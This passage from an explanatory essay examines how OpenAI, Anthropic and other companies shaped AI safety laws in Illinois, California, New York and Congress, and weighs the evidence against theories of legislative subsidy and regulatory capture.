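*Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes months of private talks that included OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in the state capital. Edly-Allen had sponsored a stricter bill with a child protection section, and Anthropic supported its House version, HB 4705. She switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" raised in the negotiations. Moore does not report whose red lines they were.

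SB 315 therefore ended up much closer to the bills Anthropic had backed than to SB 3444, though it lacked those bills' child protection rules. Anthropic was not solely responsible for this, since California and New York had already supplied most of the structure and AI safety organisations also backed the bill.

The package appeared with about two weeks left in the legislative session, and the leader of the House Democrats' AI working group said her colleagues were still taking "a deep dive" into its contents. Lawmakers passed the bill before the end of May. SB 3444 was still in committee in April. Governor JB Pritzker signed the new law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that he blamed the lack of a similar federal law partly on politicians in Washington who were "captive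 to special interests".

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's support for SB 315 was part of a plan that Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls "reverse federalism", in which enough large states pass similar AI laws to create a national standard without Congress. He told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*) that he had modelled it on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they barred people from suing over violations.

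Lehane said that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. This case doesn't fit neatly into the subsidy model, which assumes a shared goal. OpenAI and the Illinois sponsors both wanted rules that matched those of other states, but they may not have agreed on how strict the rules should be. A company can help sponsors match a bill to other states' rules while opposing them on how strict it should be.

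Cunningham also talked about creating a "de facto national standard", and told Capitol News Illinois that legislators had modelled their package on California's and New York's laws to achieve it. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, writes that they did so "at the urging of industry lobbyists". The senators said they were motivated partly by the lack of federal policy. Both accounts can be true, because a legislator who already wanted to act could have taken the idea of a matching law from a lobbyist. The shared phrase does not show who used it first.

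The audits are the best evidence that OpenAI did not simply get its way. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that has often clashed with the company, had expected it to push for a copy of the California and New York laws with no audits, and said he was pleasantly surprised. Lehane's explanation was that fairly strong safety rules could help reverse the public's growing opposition to AI. The anger over SB 3444 probably also made it harder for the company to oppose audits a few weeks later.

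The Illinois law's provision for federal rules is also hard to trace to one company. SB 3444 would have let developers qualify through an agreement with a federal agency and would have stopped applying once overlapping federal rules existed. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers can meet some of the enacted law's requirements by following substantially equivalent federal standards. But California's earlier law has a similar provision, so legislators could have taken the idea from there instead of from SB 3444.

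OpenAI has since hired more people for this work. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) lists recruits who had run state policy for Amazon and Meta. One of them, a Republican who used to work for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, will cover the Southeast. He should know which legislators there are likely to welcome the company's help. That matters because the strategy has so far worked mainly in Democratic states.

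### Anthropic's federal draft

Both companies would have preferred a single federal law to a series of state ones. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. That month The Next Web described the draft and the reaction to it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could therefore refuse to act on strong evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon if the agency had no evidence that anyone was about to use it that way. The strict test does protect developers from officials who would block a model on weak evidence. The draft also did not require model evaluators to be licensed, which left less control over who was qualified to judge a developer's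 safety work.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which gave them another reason to worry. Anthropic replied that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Anthropic's role in the drafting is much clearer than OpenAI's role in SB 3444. Critics could also read Anthropic's draft while the company was still circulating it, and they got a promise of changes within days or weeks. Workday's template became public only after legislators in six states had introduced bills that resembled it.

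## Is it subsidy or regulatory capture?

A company that helps write a law it will have to obey can be accused of regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to have regulation made or applied to serve itself instead of the public. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

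One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that every American state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Limits were tighter in states where the average rail journey was short and trucks therefore competed more directly with trains, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds of cargo on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and could therefore take the railway's business. But limits were also looser where the roads were better, as they would be if states were trying to protect their roads.

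Stigler worked backwards from who gained to what a law was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that shortcut. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In their own definition, capture happens when an industry, by its "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore:

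1. give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry meant to cause this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard may miss real cases. The closest American example they can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they question the proof that the airlines caused the policy.

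In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter in the book, Carpenter warns that a rule that matches an industry's wishes does not prove capture. Legislators may have been representing constituents who shared those wishes, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing. Illinois' SB 315, for example, suited OpenAI, but AI safety organisations also backed it.

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if the industry's influence makes a regulation less useful but still better for the public than no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud and liability for harm. The risk of capture justifies that conclusion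 only if the capture would be strong, because even a hiring law with a wide exemption may protect some applicants. However, a weak federal law can leave people worse off if it preempts state laws that protected them better.

### Early accounts of capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, made an early attempt to describe how capture might happen in AI. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

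Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Ten interviews covered industry's influence on academic research, and nine covered its management of the information policymakers receive. Influence through the media and deference to the industry's status came up in seven each. These figures reflect what experts thought important after seeing a list, not how often companies used each method or whether it worked.

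Most of the experts feared weak rules or no rules, whereas Stigler had emphasised rules that keep out competitors. Most also thought that industry had not captured US AI policy, at least by early 2024. They named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. It would therefore be hard to agree on an account of the public interest, which is Carpenter and Moss's first condition.

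Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, later listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and violations or disputed interpretations of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The researchers want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it there is. Some of the 249 instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, since a company can break copyright law without changing the law or how officials enforce it.

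### What each theory predicts

| | Subsidy | Exchange | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company approaches | Allies, especially strong or productive ones | Legislators whose vote or effort it can buy, often undecided ones | Anyone with power over the rule, including governors and agencies |
| What the legislator wanted beforehand | The same goal as the company | Something else, or nothing much | Possibly a strict law |
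| What changes | How much the legislator gets done on the issue | The legislator's vote or effort, in return for money or favours | The content of the rule, or its enforcement |
| Who loses | People whose issues attract no such help, and opponents of the shared goal | Constituents whose interests the legislator trades away | The people who needed the rule's protection |

Subsidy and exchange describe what a lobbyist does, while capture describes an outcome and what caused it. A company could therefore capture a law through free drafting alone, but it could also do a lot of free drafting without capturing the law.

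It is difficult to tell subsidy from capture when a legislator and a company both want an AI law but disagree about its content. Hall and Deardorff assume that lobbyists and the legislators they help share an objective, and that legislators can usually tell what a group wants from the group's past testimony and reports. In their conclusion, they concede that even allies' purposes "can diverge at softer angles" over the details of a law. The lobbyist may then have a reason to mislead the legislator, and the help may no longer serve the legislator's aim.

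Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator wants to protect job applicants from biased software. Her staff's bill would cover every hiring tool but has a 40% chance of passing. A company offers her a finished bill and its public support, which together raise the chance to 80%, but its bill exempts some tools. If 60% of tools remain covered, expected coverage rises from 40% to 48% and she should accept. If only 30% remain covered, expected coverage falls to 24%. The chance of passing a law doubles in both cases, so a researcher who counted bills passed would record a successful subsidy either way.

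Critics of Workday's "controlling factor" clause believe it would do the second kind of damage. They have a clear account of the public interest, in which applicants deserve protection whenever software screens them out. Workday also wrote the clause and sent it to legislators. But nobody has shown what the bills would have said without the template, and Workday defends the clause's distinction. Carpenter and Moss call it capture only if an industry knowingly pushes regulation away from the public interest, and the evidence does not settle whether Workday did. It does support a narrower criticism, that legislators who wanted to protect applicants introduced text that could defeat their purpose.

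The liability shield in Illinois' SB 3444 would have been easier to call capture, because it would have directly benefited developers at the expense of anyone their models harmed. But it never became law, and Anthropic's federal bill was still a draft when it leaked.

US Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has pointed out, according to the online magazine ProMarket, that too few studies examine whether industry pressure explains departures from what the legislature intended. Legislative intent is easier to establish than the public interest, so it is a more practical standard for detecting capture when an agency ignores a statute. That standard is much less useful when a company helped to write the statute, because an agency that applies the company's exemption is doing what the legislature enacted.

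### What companies tell federal agencies

Congress leaves many details of its laws to federal agencies, which usually must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finalizing it. Companies can use this process for information capture, which means gaining control over regulatory decisions by supplying most of the technical information behind them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit.

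Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They dropped duplicates and comments under two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

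| Commenter | Citations, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

Businesses supplied less evidence than every other type of organisation, though more than individuals. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues interpret this difference as a division of labour in which companies make informal arguments and leave legal ones to the associations that represent them. If so, counting only the evidence from companies understates what their industry supplies.

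Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. Thirty-eight organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and ten of them were businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the risk of information capture through comments comes from a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole.

This is good evidence against the idea that companies bury agencies in research citations, but much weaker evidence about their influence. Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not what regulators did with it, and many of the dockets have not led to a rule to compare with the comments. Adjusting for length also removes part of the volume that worried Wagner, and businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group. A developer may also be the only one who knows how its model behaved in testing. It can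 tell an agency about the results without citing anything, and the agency may have no other source to check them against.

An agency may cite a comment without changing the rule in response. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise, covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to build a record they could defend in court. A citation to a company's comment is therefore poor evidence that the company got its way. Even when the text did change, the agency may have already planned the change. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors have nonetheless found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate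 influence on final rules.

### Pressure on governors and sponsors

Some of what AI companies do is not legislative help. On 11 August 2025, while California was considering rules for advanced AI models, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it was asking California to accept steps it had taken or was about to take.

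Lehane's best argument was that federal bodies, unlike states, can run tests that need classified expertise or sensitive information. But an agreement to test a model for national security risks does not cover everything a state might want to regulate, and a company can sign a code without following it. The letter also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily. Stigler would have expected an established company to want those rules to apply to smaller developers.

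California's eventual law lets developers meet some requirements by following equivalent federal standards. This provision resembles part of the request but is narrower, and the resemblance does not show that the letter led to it.

The subsidy model explains little about such a letter, because OpenAI was trying to change what a governor with veto power would accept, not saving an overworked ally time on a bill. Lehane told Politico that he and OpenAI's other lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors, who were sensitive to the risk that their states would lose some of the AI economy if a law was too strict. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

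New York's RAISE Act imposes safety rules on developers of advanced AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that OpenAI had weakened it, largely by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to bring it close to California's law. Calvin is not a neutral witness, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on the California law. Lehane's account supports Calvin's description of how OpenAI sought to change the act, but not his claim about how much of the change OpenAI caused. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico. If Calvin is right, the case fits the capture column of the table better than the subsidy column, because the content of the law changed and its sponsor did not get the law they had set out to pass.

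Super PACs then put a different kind of pressure on the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. These groups can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By May 2026, Leading the Future, a super PAC network partly funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had spent well over $1 million against the sponsor's House campaign. Other super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races.

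Hall and Deardorff joke that a lobbyist cannot "de-subsidize" an opponent's office without kidnapping the staff, but defeating the opponent at an election has a fairly similar effect. One of their objections to exchange theory is that the typical PAC contribution, under $1,000, is too small to buy much. That objection does not apply to a sum more than a thousand times larger. The spending may also discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring similar bills, though Politico's report gives no evidence that it has. Brockman's donations are not the same as a decision by OpenAI.

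### Unequal help and useful expertise

Lobbying can be unfair even when nobody threatens or pays anyone. Hall and Deardorff first argue in its favour that members of Congress never have time to represent all their constituents on every issue, and that lobbyists give them more time. But the extra time goes mainly to causes whose supporters can afford lobbyists. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States in 2023.

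Other constituents may gain when lobbying works like a simple grant, but lobbying that works like a matching grant can draw staff away from their problems. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying violates the principle of equal representation even if constituents without lobbyists gain a little, because those with lobbyists gain more.

"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" contrasts two visits to a legislator's office. In one, a lobbyist arrives the night after a fundraiser with a PAC cheque and suggests that the legislator take a position they are inclined to oppose. A legislator who agrees has acted unethically and may have broken the law. In the other, the lobbyist offers help with something the legislator already supports, and the legislator is grateful. Some task far down the office's list goes undone, but nobody there knows which one, or whether they would have reached it anyway. Some of the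 legislator's constituents lose out, which a ban on gifts would not prevent, yet the legislator can sincerely say that lobbyists just help them do their job.

There is also a good case for accepting industry's help. Reiss (2014) argues that close ties with industry can give an agency better information, increase compliance and prevent unintended consequences, and that hostile relations have drawbacks too. Industry's help should be compared with the realistic alternatives. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation desirable, particularly in AI, where regulators need technical expertise.

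This argument is strongest on questions of fact. A developer probably knows better than a senator how much its engineers can find out about a safety incident within 72 hours, so its advice on a reporting deadline is useful. But the developer has no special expertise in who should bear the cost if its model kills a hundred people. A legislator with few staff can also sometimes introduce a bill without relying on a company's text. The civil rights template from the Lawyers' Committee, for example, matched more bills than Workday's did.
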